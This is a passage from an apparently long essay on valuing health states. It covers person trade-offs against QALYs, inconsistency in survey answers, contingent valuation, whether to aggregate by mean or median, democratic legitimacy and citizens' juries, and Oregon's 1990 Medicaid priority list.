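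Person trade-offs and QALYs conflict most clearly over paraplegia. Suppose a woman finds 40 years in full health as good as 50 years with paraplegia, which gives paraplegia a weight of 0.8. If an infection threatens people who would otherwise live another 40 years, saving a healthy person adds 40 QALYs and saving someone with paraplegia adds 32. In QALYs, saving 100 healthy people is then worth as much as saving 125 people with paraplegia, since both add 4,000.

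In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) asked 22 Americans both time trade-off and person trade-off questions. The median time trade-off implied that saving 130 people with paraplegia would be as good as saving 100 healthy people. When asked directly, 91% said that the two groups counted equally, but only 25% of the time trade-offs had implied this. Participants thought aloud as they answered, and 5% mentioned a principle such as equality or avoiding discrimination during the time trade-off, compared with 68% during the person trade-off. One woman was willing to exchange years of life for perfect health in the time trade-off, which concerned two imaginary friends, but she likened preferring the healthy group to choosing by race or sex.

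If saving both groups counts equally, paraplegia must have a weight of 1 in the QALY formula, but then curing it adds nothing. John, Millum and Wasserman discuss this problem, the "QALY trap", in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources without Discriminating against People with Disabilities*. Their solution is a moderate form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. For instance, if gains to people with paraplegia counted 1.25 times as much, saving one of them would be worth 32 × 1.25 = 40, the same as saving a healthy person, and a cure that added 8 QALYs would still be worth 10.

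A second group in Damschroder's study shows that people do care about preventing paraplegia. The median participant thought that treating 135 people with spinal injuries, who would otherwise become paraplegic, was as good as saving 100 lives. Each treatment then counts as 0.74 of a life, so paraplegia has a weight of only 0.26, which is inconsistent with the weight of 1 implied by the first group's answers. But the groups contained different people, and with only 22 in each, the medians are unreliable. Even when both groups answered the same time trade-off question, the median weight was about 0.77 in one and 0.43 in the other.

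A larger survey, reported in *Life-Saving Treatments and Disabilities* (Ubel, Richardson and Pinto Prades, 1999), found a similar pattern. People gave equal importance to saving patients who were already paraplegic and patients who would return to perfect health. They gave lower priority to patients who would become paraplegic from their illness, especially if another treatment could have prevented it. A QALY calculation treats the two paraplegic groups alike, because both would live with the same condition afterwards. The respondents seem to have thought it fair to judge a treatment by its results but unfair to hold an existing disability against a patient. However, only 250 of the 605 respondents passed the researchers' consistency checks, so the finding may describe careful respondents better than the public.

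The equal ranking also differs from what Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose. If life with paraplegia is worse for the people who live it, an observer with an equal chance of being any of the patients would rather save the healthy group. Most participants therefore either believed the two lives were equally good or thought a rescuer shouldn't compare them. Their comments about prejudice and equal worth suggest many thought the comparison was wrong.

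### Answers that don't multiply

If a person trade-off measures how much each outcome matters, people's answers should combine by multiplication. Someone who thinks that one cure of A is worth ten cures of B, and one cure of B is worth ten cures of C, should think that one cure of A is worth 100 cures of C. *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 39 master's students and found that none of them met even a minimum standard of consistency.

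*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) found the same problem among economics students. The researchers asked each student how bad several conditions were, then offered choices between treating groups of patients that, by the student's own answers, should have been equally good. The students valued treating severely ill people from ten to 100,000 times more highly than their earlier answers implied. But their choices also conflicted with each other, since a treatment that seemed ten times as valuable as another in one comparison could seem a hundred times as valuable in a different one.

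One explanation is that people apply rules of fairness instead of weighing amounts. Suppose a man thinks that the sickest patients should come first unless about ten times as many others could benefit. He will answer "ten" when comparing A with B, B with C and A with C. If the numbers measure severity, his last answer should be 100, but "ten" is a sensible application of his rule.

*Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) tested this explanation by also asking people how many times as bad one condition was as another. This question doesn't involve treating anyone, so fairness can't explain inconsistent answers to it. On average, the 20 participants judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these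 figures implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being both blind and deaf, but when participants compared the two directly, their average answer was 0.106.

The chains break even when no patients are involved, so they are weak evidence that people follow rules. Baron and colleagues suspect that people start from one condition and adjust too little for the differences between it and the others. The recorded comments in Damschroder's study are much better evidence, and they suggest that whether people follow rules depends on the choice. Participants often mentioned principles other than maximising benefit when comparing lives, but only 15% did so when comparing severe breathlessness with moderate leg pain. Even in that comparison, a few would have cured 100 breathless people before relieving leg pain in six billion others, a view that no finite number can express.

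Researchers can train or filter respondents to make the numbers more consistent. Baron and colleagues found that practice on one kind of question improved answers to another. Dolan and Tsuchiya, in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, found that very few individuals gave consistent chains of trade-offs between patients of different ages, but the average answers were consistent once people with contradictory rankings were excluded. However, Mansley and Elbasha (2003), in *Preferences and person trade‐offs*, show that a rational person can break a consistency rule that participants had to follow in surveys for global estimates of disease, so correcting that person's answers replaces her moral view with the researchers'.

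### Paying for a good cause

Environmental economists face a similar problem with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks what people would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Sagoff notes in *Some Problems with Environmental Economics* that they use it for things such as scenic beauty and the preservation of species. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a team led by the economist Richard Carson found that the median American household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill. Nationally, this came to $2.8 billion, although most households would never see that coast.

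In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that the amounts people say they would pay for public goods measure "the purchase of moral satisfaction". They had telephoned three groups of people in Vancouver. The first group's median offer was $50 for better environmental services of every kind, including disaster preparation. The second group's median offer was also $50, but for disaster preparation alone, and the third group's was $25 for just rescue equipment and trained staff. When people in the first group divided up their offers, the median share for equipment and staff was $1. The median amount for the same good was therefore $25 or $1, depending on whether people had thought about the larger cause first. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the good feeling of contributing, which depends little on how much the money achieves.

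In a study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl drown. People told that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average. Those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. The average offer per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

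Critics replied that the questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have thought all three losses were small. The sums might also reflect a conviction that doesn't depend on the number of birds. Someone who thinks oil companies have a duty to cover their ponds may offer the same amount to see that duty enforced whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are at risk. That would be a coherent moral view, but dividing her $80 by the number of birds would not show what she thinks a bird is worth.

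In 1992, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by Arrow and another Nobel laureate, Robert Solow, whether courts could rely on contingent valuation. In January 1993, the panel concluded that good surveys could provide a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended face-to-face interviews and a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax, with reminders that paying it would leave respondents less money for other things. It would reject a survey whose answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage.

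Carson argued in 1997 that well-run surveys pass this test. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and most found that people would pay significantly more for the larger amount. He blamed the failures largely on vague descriptions and on quick interviews by telephone or in shopping centres. These studies refute the claim that people always ignore scale, but a statistically significant increase can still be very small. Economic theory doesn't determine how large the increase should be, because people have limited money and may care less about each additional bird. A survey can therefore pass the test without showing that what people would pay measures how much the damage matters.

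### How strong is a conviction?

A single measure of how strongly someone holds a moral view would have to combine how certain she is, how serious she thinks the wrong is, and what she would sacrifice for her view. She may be certain that reading a colleague's letters is wrong but think it a minor wrong. She may also be unsure whether eating meat is wrong but think that, if it is, the wrong is enormous. Willingness to pay measures what she would sacrifice, which also depends on her income. The person trade-off comes closer to measuring how much she thinks an outcome matters.

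Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, work out when such answers form a proper scale. First, programmes must be equally good if they give every patient the same prospects, as the two coin-toss plans for Ada and Ben did. Second, it must not matter which patient receives an improvement. If respondents also satisfy the other standard assumptions and think that helping m people in one way is as good as helping n people in another, then:

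n ÷ m = value of the first improvement ÷ value of the second

To calculate weights for health states, researchers also need the values of improvements to add up. Moving one person from death to paraplegia and another from paraplegia to full health must be worth as much as moving one person from death to full health. Anyone who thinks that saving the life of someone with paraplegia is as good as saving the life of someone healthy, and that curing paraplegia is also worth something, rejects this condition.

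Doctor and colleagues tested the conditions on 113 students. Only about 40% were indifferent in each of two tests of the first condition, and about a quarter were indifferent in both. Most also rejected adding, preferring a small improvement for each of two groups to a large improvement for only one, although the final states of health were the same. A scale of moral importance fits these students' choices poorly, but the choices were not confused, since many students seem to have cared about who gets a chance to benefit.

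People do seem able to rank outcomes. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* found little inconsistency when students compared health states in pairs, without having to say how many times better one was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes comparing two values from measuring them on a common scale. For example, a judge can find one crime worse than another without being able to say how many times worse it is.

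In the 1990s, Kahneman and two colleagues asked nearly 900 adults in Texas to judge companies that had injured people. Participants largely agreed about which conduct was most outrageous and which deserved the most punishment. But the punitive damages they awarded varied enormously, because nobody had told them how many dollars corresponded to a given degree of outrage. Person trade-offs use a clearer unit, a life rather than a dollar of punishment. Even so, *An Empirical Assessment of the Person Trade-Off* (Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen, 2008) describes a survey of 580 Danes that produced a weight of about 0.6 for the worst state on the EQ-5D, although the same people had ranked that state below immediate death.

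Moral convictions are sensitive to amounts. Caspi and colleagues found that people paid between 78% and 124% more to preserve a lottery's result if the lawyer at stake would do more for the client. Conviction may therefore vary in strength without having a unit of measurement. A health service that divides a budget between rescues and cures still adopts an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone believes in that rate. Surveys can show that nearly everyone would think it wrong to set the rate at 1,000 cures of paraplegia to one life, but they can't show that 1.35 is right and 1.5 is wrong.

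### From "most people think it right" to "it is right"

Suppose a large survey confirmed that 91% of people in a country think a paraplegic person's life is as worth saving as a healthy person's. Concluding that the two lives really are equally worth saving requires another bridging premise, such as that whatever most people judge to be right is right.

The economist Robin Hanson defends something close to this in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He is replying to fellow economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that justice can't be reduced to satisfying preferences. Hanson accepts that people making moral choices for others don't always give those others what they want. But he argues that if the choices are consistent, they too reveal preferences, and these describe exactly what the choosers regard as good and just. He attributes inconsistent choices to consistent preferences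 plus avoidable error. He adds that in a real moral dispute, nobody offers to let an analyst's moral preferences replace her own on the grounds that hers are confused.

This is a good reply to an official who dismisses the public's moral views as mere wants and then acts on his own views. But it shows only what people value, and they may be wrong to value it. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. If the majority's consistent judgement made something right, interracial marriage would have been wrong in 1958, but it is much more plausible that the majority was mistaken.

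Consistent answers can still be prejudiced. Someone who always counts a foreigner's life as half a compatriot's will give perfectly consistent trade-offs, while someone who is struggling to be fair may contradict herself. Prejudice still appears in surveys. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars, participants tended to spare executives over homeless people.

A weaker premise is that widespread agreement is evidence of what is right. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason for trusting majorities. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If each has a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 2%. People who absorbed the same prejudice as children may well have a less than 50% chance of being right on the questions it affects, and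 they don't judge independently.

The value of the evidence therefore depends on how people reached their judgements. The philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to considered judgements, which people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. He proposed adjusting these judgements and general principles to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Nord and colleagues use the same term for their test of QALY weights, but in their version a conflict always counts against the weights. Rawls's method allows correction in both directions, so a respondent who learns that her trade-off leaves no value for curing paraplegia might reject the QALY formula or change her answer.

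Damschroder and colleagues let participants reconsider after showing them their person trade-off answer beside the one predicted from their time trade-off. In the two groups asked about saving lives, roughly six in ten said that the questions were about different things. One woman explained that the time trade-off had asked how paraplegia would affect her, while the person trade-off asked who was more worthy of saving, and "as people, I value them equally." A judgement that people keep after such a challenge is better evidence than a first reaction. People who never took the survey can also assess her reason, and if it is sound, it would still be sound if only 30% of the public accepted it.

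Many questions have no answer that nearly everyone accepts. Among the participants who compared preventing paraplegia with saving lives, 45% thought prevention was at least as valuable and the rest disagreed. The median of 135 lies between these views, and perhaps hardly anyone in the group thought it was right. A health service still has to choose, and it owes an explanation to the patients who lose by its choice, including those who think it chose wrongly.

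## Can an elicited number show what the public accepts as fair?

A health service could tell patients who lose out that it followed a rule they had accepted, or at least could reasonably accept. It then wouldn't need to show that its weights measure well-being or that the majority's moral views are true. The weights would be terms for sharing a limited budget, and their authority would come from agreement.

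### Acceptance and acceptability

People accept an arrangement when they actually agree to it, whereas an arrangement is acceptable if they could reasonably agree to it. A slave may agree to work because his owner threatens to kill him, but the arrangement isn't acceptable. A patient who loses a fair lottery for the only available liver may refuse to accept the result, even though he had good reason to agree to the lottery before the draw.

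A survey can measure acceptance by describing a rule and asking people whether they agree to it. The surveys behind value sets don't do this. Someone can answer a time trade-off question about her own life and still object to any use of her answer to rank treatments for strangers.

No survey can measure acceptability directly, because acceptability depends on people's reasons rather than on how many people agree. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, comparing individuals' objections one at a time. In his best-known example, a television engineer is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. If we added up everyone's interests, a large enough audience would outweigh the engineer. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him, because no single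 viewer would lose anything comparable. A QALY calculation adds up small benefits in the way Scanlon rejects, however carefully researchers have collected the weights.

Surveys can still provide evidence about acceptability. If people understand a rule and would gain from it but still call it unfair, they have probably noticed a reason against it. For example, some healthy Americans refused to rank themselves above people with paraplegia.

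### Agreeing on the rules in advance

The economist James Buchanan wanted economists to study how people reach agreements, instead of calculating what would be best for society. His field, constitutional economics, distinguishes between choosing rules and making choices under them. Card players agree on the rules before the deal, and then each tries to win. A player with a bad hand can't call the rules unfair just because he is losing.

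Buchanan argued that people want rules, even though rules restrict them, because they make cooperation possible. Each member of a health insurance fund would like it to pay for everything he might need, but if it did this for every member, contributions would become unaffordable. All the members can therefore gain from an enforceable limit on what each can claim.

Some health economists now use this idea to interpret preference surveys. They see cost-effectiveness analysis as a way to settle conflicts between members of a fund, not to maximise anything. A fund without a known rule still has to ration care, but it does so unpredictably and may refuse even urgent treatment. Members who don't know what illnesses they will get therefore have a reason to prefer a known rule.

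Suppose a fund has 10,000 members, each with a 1% chance of getting disease X and a 1% chance of getting disease Y, and can afford to treat only one of the diseases. Treatment adds 3 QALYs for a patient with X and 5 for a patient with Y. Treating Y yields about 500 QALYs in total and treating X about 300. Treating Y also gives each member a larger expected benefit, 0.05 QALYs instead of 0.03. All members can therefore agree to maximise the total, even if each cares only about their own expected benefit.

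Now suppose 50 members learn that they carry a gene that gives them a 50% chance of getting X. Treating X is worth 1.5 QALYs to each of them and treating Y is still worth only 0.05, so they have no self-interested reason to accept the rule. People with disabilities are in a similar position if a fund counts fewer QALYs for saving their lives.

Survey answers can express more than self-interest. An adult without children may say that free yoga classes would be better for her, but that the fund should first pay to treat children with severe hereditary diseases. On the constitutional reading, her answer is a judgement about which rule is fair. She may have reached it without estimating how much benefit each option would produce.

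Advocates of this reading argue that people's aims in life differ too much to be measured on any common scale, and that a mean like 0.727 may match nobody's preferences. They also think that averaging the choices people make under a set of rules is the wrong way to find out which rules they would agree to.

These are good reasons not to call a mean "society's preference". But a fund could still legitimately use one if its members agreed to settle their differences by averaging, as buyers and sellers sometimes split the difference over a price. The average would then have authority only because of that agreement, and valuation surveys include no questions about it.

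The proposed alternative has two steps. First, a group of patients, doctors, payers, elected politicians and experts discusses which criteria should count and agrees on provisional weights. It also decides how far each weight could change without making an important difference. Then researchers survey the population to see whether enough people, perhaps two-thirds, would choose weights within those limits. If not, the group has to justify its weights. The discussion gives people a chance to correct ill-considered views, and the survey guards against a forceful speaker swaying the group.

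Nobody has yet tried the full procedure, but existing data suggest that few weights would pass the second step. In *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences*, Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017) describe a survey in which 443 people in the UK valued the EQ-5D-5L state 32442, which includes severe pain and severe trouble with usual activities. Four values (−1, 0, 0.5 and 1) made up 37% of the answers. A range narrower than 0.5 can include at most one of them, so two-thirds of the public are unlikely to agree on a weight precise enough to be useful.

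The second step also measures how close people's own weights are to the group's, which is different from acceptance. Someone who values the state at 0.5 might accept 0.4 as a fair compromise. Someone else might value it at exactly 0.4 yet think it wrong to rank patients by such numbers. A better test would be to show people the rule, explain who would gain and lose from it, and ask whether they could accept it.

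### Who has to agree?

Buchanan's ideal was unanimity, since only everyone's voluntary consent shows that a rule benefits everyone. Unanimity protects minorities, but it gives a veto to people who do well out of present arrangements. In a compulsory insurance fund, for example, a rich and healthy member could block any rule that raised his contributions. Requiring only two-thirds support removes the veto, but then a rule can pass without everyone's consent, and dissenting members have to keep paying, unlike shoppers, who can go elsewhere if they dislike a shop's terms.

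A defender of the rule could reply that the dissenters would have agreed to it if they hadn't known how healthy they were going to be. This claim about acceptability may be true, but a survey of people who know their own health can't confirm it. Children and people with severe dementia can't take the survey, so someone else has to judge what they could reasonably accept.

Consent also depends on the alternatives. A poor woman may agree to a rule that excludes her most expensive treatment because she would otherwise have no insurance. Advocates of the constitutional reading acknowledge this problem and suggest bringing ethical arguments into the group's discussion. This might well lead to a fairer rule, but part of its justification would then come from the ethical arguments instead of from consent.

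The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin argue that a fair procedure requires a health authority to publish its reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people would regard as relevant, and hear appeals. A patient who loses under such a procedure hasn't consented to the decision, but she knows the grounds for it and can challenge them. If she is given only a value set, she learns that her state of health has a weight of 0.727 but gets no reason to accept that figure.

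### Respect for persons

The British economist Alan Williams, who pioneered the QALY, gave another reason for using the public's numbers. Zameska traces it to the principle that doctors should respect their patients' autonomy. Williams argued that for health economists this means counting patients' values instead of practitioners', which in practice meant surveying the public. This argument doesn't depend on whether people choose well, just as a doctor has a duty to respect a competent patient's refusal of surgery even if the choice is a bad one.

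Zameska objects that the preferences in a value set aren't autonomous. Zameska starts from the philosopher Mikhail Valdman's view that respect for persons extends only to preferences that people have made their own. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, for example, hasn't made that craving his own. Zameska adds the philosopher Diana Meyers's condition that, to decide autonomously, people must be able to imagine the lives open to them and judge how well each would suit them.

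Survey respondents do this badly because of the focusing illusion and their neglect of adaptation. Zameska cites evidence that exercises designed to broaden their attention have failed, and that people who happened to find a coin before the task gave higher values. Some studies also found that respondents' preferences often changed between interviews weeks apart.

People also misjudge the future when they choose careers, so the argument might seem to count against those choices too. Zameska replies that valuation interviews are an especially bad setting for autonomous decisions. Respondents have to judge unfamiliar illnesses in limited time, while someone facing a real operation could take weeks and consult her family and doctor.

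This reply makes autonomy depend heavily on how well people predict. A frightened patient may refuse an operation because she imagines its aftermath as poorly as any survey respondent would, but her doctor should still respect the refusal because it is her body. Survey respondents have no such authority over other people's treatment, which is a more serious problem for Williams than their bad predictions. Even if a healthy man's time trade-off were perfectly autonomous, respect for his autonomy would be a reason to let it guide his own treatment, not a stranger's.

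A value set also leaves out the preferences of the patient whose health is being valued. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, points out that an improvement in someone's health is valued by society's average preference, which will generally differ from her own. If a woman would give up half her remaining life to escape pain and a man hardly minds the same pain, relieving it counts equally for both. Respect for persons therefore gives a public body some reason to ask people what they think, but much less reason to apply the average to everyone.

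### May an agency use its own values?

Democratic legitimacy is a better reason to consult people about the treatment of strangers. The public pays for the health service and lives under its decisions, and nobody elected the staff of NICE. If officials relied on their own view of how bad depression is compared with back pain, patients could ask what gave officials the right to decide. Economists who advise governments face the same question. Manski (*What is the General Welfare?*, 2025) notes that they try to judge policies by society's values instead of a dictator's, but usually have to guess what society's values are. He warns that some choose assumptions that justify the policies they already favour.

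Researchers who use survey data still decide whose answers count. According to Schneider, the study behind the older UK value set excluded 399 participants, or 12%, because some of their answers were missing. That is like discarding spoilt ballot papers. Other studies have dropped people whose answers looked irrational, such as those who refused to give up any years of life. Devlin and colleagues point out that this refusal may rest on religious belief. Excluding people for it would then be like discarding a clear vote because the voter had religious reasons for it.

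Democracies also let unelected bodies make value judgements. Parliament can give an agency this task, change its instructions and hold it to account. NICE's *Our principles* states that its committees have to judge what distribution of scarce resources is fair. An agency with such a clear mandate doesn't need survey support for every judgement, although it should explain each one.

Schroeder (2019) argues in *Which values should be built into economic measures?* that economists have strong reason to build fixed values into their measures, even though people disagree about how to do it. In health care, a fixed value set stops each drug company from choosing the weights that favour its own product. But a set drawn up by a parliamentary committee would do this equally well. An agency that claims special democratic authority for the public's average needs to show that the average represents what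 the public wants.

### Is an average the will of the public?

Suppose three people value two health states. They give state A values of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, and all give state B 0.5. The mean is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so a value set based on means ranks B higher. The median is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so a value set based on medians ranks A higher. A would also win a vote, because two of the three people prefer it.

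The mean favours B because the third person thinks A is worse than being dead. He would lose 1.1 by moving from B to A, while the other two would gain 0.4 each. If one person's 0.1 matters as much as another's, his loss is larger than their combined gain. A majority vote ignores the size of gains and losses, so small benefits to two people can outweigh a very large loss for one.

The mean doesn't reliably protect the third person either. If a fourth person joins who also values A at 0.9, the mean for A rises to 0.525 and A overtakes B, although life in A would be just as terrible for the third person. A also wins among the original three if the survey doesn't allow values below −0.25, because the mean is then about 0.52. On Scanlon's approach, the third person's objection would be equally strong in all these cases.

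The same conflict occurs in real value sets. Schneider examined the values that 735 people in the older UK survey gave to 11131, the state in the three-level questionnaire with extreme pain or discomfort and no other problems. The mean was 0.24, the median was 0.43, and 58% of people would have preferred a value above the mean. The most common value was 1, which implies that extreme pain is no worse than full health, but only 72 people gave it and 90% wanted a lower one. In the newer survey, the values for state 32442 had a mean of 0.38 and a median of 0.50, and the most common value was 1.

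The choice between the mean and the median can change decisions. Devlin and colleagues cite a British study from 1985 in which one question about safety produced a mean value of a statistical life of £1.43 million and a median of £500,000. A new road junction that costs £1 million for each death it prevents is worth building at the mean but not at the median. The researchers who ran the study acknowledged that using the mean would let a minority with very high values decide for an unwilling majority.

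The mean can also rank two states differently from most respondents. Roberts and Dolan, in *To what extent do people prefer health states with higher values?*, reanalysed the survey behind the older UK set. On average, the values of two states had to differ by 0.20 before 70% of respondents agreed about which was better. In that set, a state with some problems walking and no pain has a value of 0.850, while a state with some pain and no problems walking has a value of 0.796. The gap of 0.054 is too small to assume that a large majority would prefer the state with walking problems.

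The result casts doubt on only some small differences. Hardly anyone would prefer to have pain on top of trouble walking, so people can agree that the painkiller in the earlier example is an improvement, even though it adds only 0.123. They are more likely to disagree when a health service has to choose between relieving pain and restoring mobility.

### Would the median or a vote do better?

The median seems more democratic than the mean because extreme answers can't pull it up or down. For a single state, no majority wants a value higher or lower than the median. But the median can misrepresent the majority's ranking of two states, as Schneider shows with another group of three. They value one state at 0.65, 0.94 and 0.34, and a second at 0.44, 0.83 and 0.98. Two of the three prefer the first state, but the second has both the higher median (0.83 against 0.65) and the higher mean (0.75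 against 0.64).

Medians can also hide improvements. In the survey that Devlin and colleagues describe, slight problems with walking, slight pain and slight anxiety each had a median value of 1, the same as full health. A health service using those medians would count a cure for slight pain as worth nothing. The mean at least gives some weight to the people who said they would make a sacrifice to avoid slight pain.

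A series of majority votes may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three people rank pain, immobility and depression from best to worst. The first person's order is pain, immobility, depression. The second's is immobility, depression, pain, and the third's is depression, pain, immobility. Two of the three prefer pain to immobility, two prefer immobility to depression, and two prefer depression to pain. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The theorem doesn't rule out averaging, which uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but those strengths must be comparable between people.

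Schneider suggests letting respondents vote on treatments instead of averaging their weights. Researchers would use each person's own weights to calculate a treatment's cost per QALY, and record a vote in favour if the cost is below the health service's limit. Suppose the limit is £20,000 and the treatment is the painkiller that costs £15,000 over ten years. Five people think that moderate pain lowers the value of a year of life by 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean is 0.146, so the painkiller adds 1.46 QALYs over ten years and costs about £10,300 per QALY, which is below the limit. But the three people whose figures are below 0.075 would vote against it, so it would lose by three votes to two.

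This method treats people equally in one sense and shows how many of them support a decision. But it also denies patients the painkiller because three of the five people hardly mind pain, however much the other two dread it. Schneider recognises that voting ignores how strongly people feel, and doubts that his proposal will soon replace the present system. The proposal would also require detailed data on each treatment's effects and every respondent's preferences.

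Devlin and colleagues find no clear normative basis for using the mean in value sets. They suggest that researchers give decision-makers several value sets, each based on a different method, and show how widely the answers vary. This would be more honest than presenting one average as the public's view, but a health service would still have to choose which set to use.

People could help choose how to combine their preferences, since, as Manski notes, they may have preferences about that too. Researchers could show them the decisions each method would lead to and ask which method they think is fair. The answers would be better evidence of what people accept as fair than any number of time trade-offs. If people disagree about the method too, someone has to decide how to combine those answers, so a democracy eventually has to rely on a procedure it already has.

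### Surveys, votes and citizens' juries

Elections give every adult citizen the same formal power. Voters know they are making a political decision and have time to hear arguments from both sides, and those who lose can campaign and try again. In a valuation survey, most citizens have no chance to take part, and the respondents may not realise that their answers will affect other people's treatment. Schneider argues that using their answers in this way without their informed consent is undemocratic. But respondents who know how their answers will be used could exaggerate to gain more influence over the result, which voters can't do. A man who wants more money for mental health could claim that he would give up all ten years of life in the survey question to avoid depression, and so pull down the average value given to life with depression.

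A vote also determines who governs only until the next election, whereas NICE relied until August 2026 on a value set based on interviews from 1993, when nobody now under 50 was old enough to take part.

Surveys have advantages over votes. A ballot paper couldn't list 3,125 health states, a well-designed sample may resemble the population more closely than voters do, and a survey reaches people who would never join a campaign about health policy. These are good reasons for an elected government or an authorised agency to use surveys as advice, but using them to replace politics is more worrying. Ascher and Steelman (2006) warn that expert valuation of public preferences in environmental policy may crowd out more robust forms of democratic expression. Residents who oppose a dam can march and lobby, but they may struggle to challenge an official who says a statistical model already includes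 their views.

A citizens' jury gives a small group of ordinary people balanced information and time to discuss a problem. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, compare such groups with surveys. Surveys weigh many people's answers equally and always produce a result, but they ignore people's reasons, and an average can hide a large minority that disagrees. Jury members must explain their views and may change their minds when they hear a better argument. But a good discussion requires a small group, which may leave out important points of view, and published studies often don't make clear how groups reached their conclusions.

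NICE ran a permanent body of this kind, the Citizens Council, between 2002 and 2015. According to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), topics usually arose when NICE's advisory bodies met a question that required a value judgement. In 2014 the council considered which social values matter when NICE weighs fairness against efficiency, and NICE used its findings to update the principles behind its guidance. Council members could give reasons in their own words, which a value set doesn't record. But the public hadn't elected them either, so the council advised NICE and left the decisions to others.

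Baker and colleagues would combine surveys and discussions, and ask separately about general principles, policies and particular patients. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. Their example is whether to pay for expensive drugs that slightly prolong the lives of people with terminal illnesses. One citizen might refuse because the money would help other patients more, and another because she thinks the drugs prolong dying. A researcher could infer little from their shared answer about how much either of them values a year of life. But the two would still agree on the policy, and a health service could give both reasons to a patient who asks why it won't pay for the drug.

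## What happened when health authorities used the public's numbers?

Oregon needed to rank hundreds of treatments at once, whereas a citizens' jury can discuss one policy at a time. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank every pairing of a condition with a treatment, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

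### Oregon's first list

To estimate how much each treatment helped, the commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being Scale, whose original weights came from interviews with 866 people in San Diego in the 1970s. A person's score starts at 1, for perfect health. It falls by a fixed amount for a symptom and by further amounts for limits on mobility, physical activity and social activity. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), an appendix to a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of someone who is short of breath, spends most of the day in bed or in a chair, and can manage self-care but no work:

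1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605

Some of the San Diego weights look odd. Wearing glasses lowers a person's score by 0.101, more than the 0.077 for spending most of the day in bed, although the symptom that keeps someone in bed would normally lower their score further.

Oregon wanted weights from its own citizens, so in early 1990 interviewers made about 4,500 calls and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated six limits on daily life and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"), assuming that each problem was permanent. They did not have to give anything up or choose between patients. The interviewers told them only that their answers would help the commission plan future health programmes.

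The commission then divided each treatment's cost by its benefit:

cost per healthy year = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in score × years the gain lasts)

The draft list of May 1990 placed capping a tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. It also placed splints for a painful jaw just above removing an inflamed appendix. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind these rankings in 1991. A cap cost about $38 and raised the score by 0.08 for four years, or about $119 per healthy year. The surgery for ectopic pregnancy cost $4,015 and raised the score by 0.71 for 48 years, or about $118 per healthy year.

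The formula worked as intended. The state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and those small benefits together roughly equalled the benefit of the woman's remaining years of life. But the commissioners thought the result was absurd and never sent the list to the legislature.

Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed poor data. If a cap raised the score by 0.008 instead of 0.08, a healthy year would cost about $1,190 and caps would rank far below the surgery. Such an overestimate is quite plausible, since people can easily mark a minor complaint well below 100 on a rating scale if they don't have to sacrifice anything to be rid of it. Hadorn blamed a conflict between cost-effectiveness and the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death if they can.

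Better measurement might not have helped. In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, Peter Ubel and his colleagues measured how bad each economics student thought the conditions were, using a rating scale, a standard gamble or a time trade-off. None of these methods predicted the students' rationing choices, which gave the severely ill far more priority than these measurements implied.

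This supports Hadorn's explanation, because the standard gamble and the time trade-off do make people give something up. But the students' rationing choices also contradicted one another, so the commission couldn't simply have used them instead. Oregon had collected evidence of how bad people thought various conditions would be for themselves, and treated it as their judgement about which patients should come first.

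### Judgement replaces the formula

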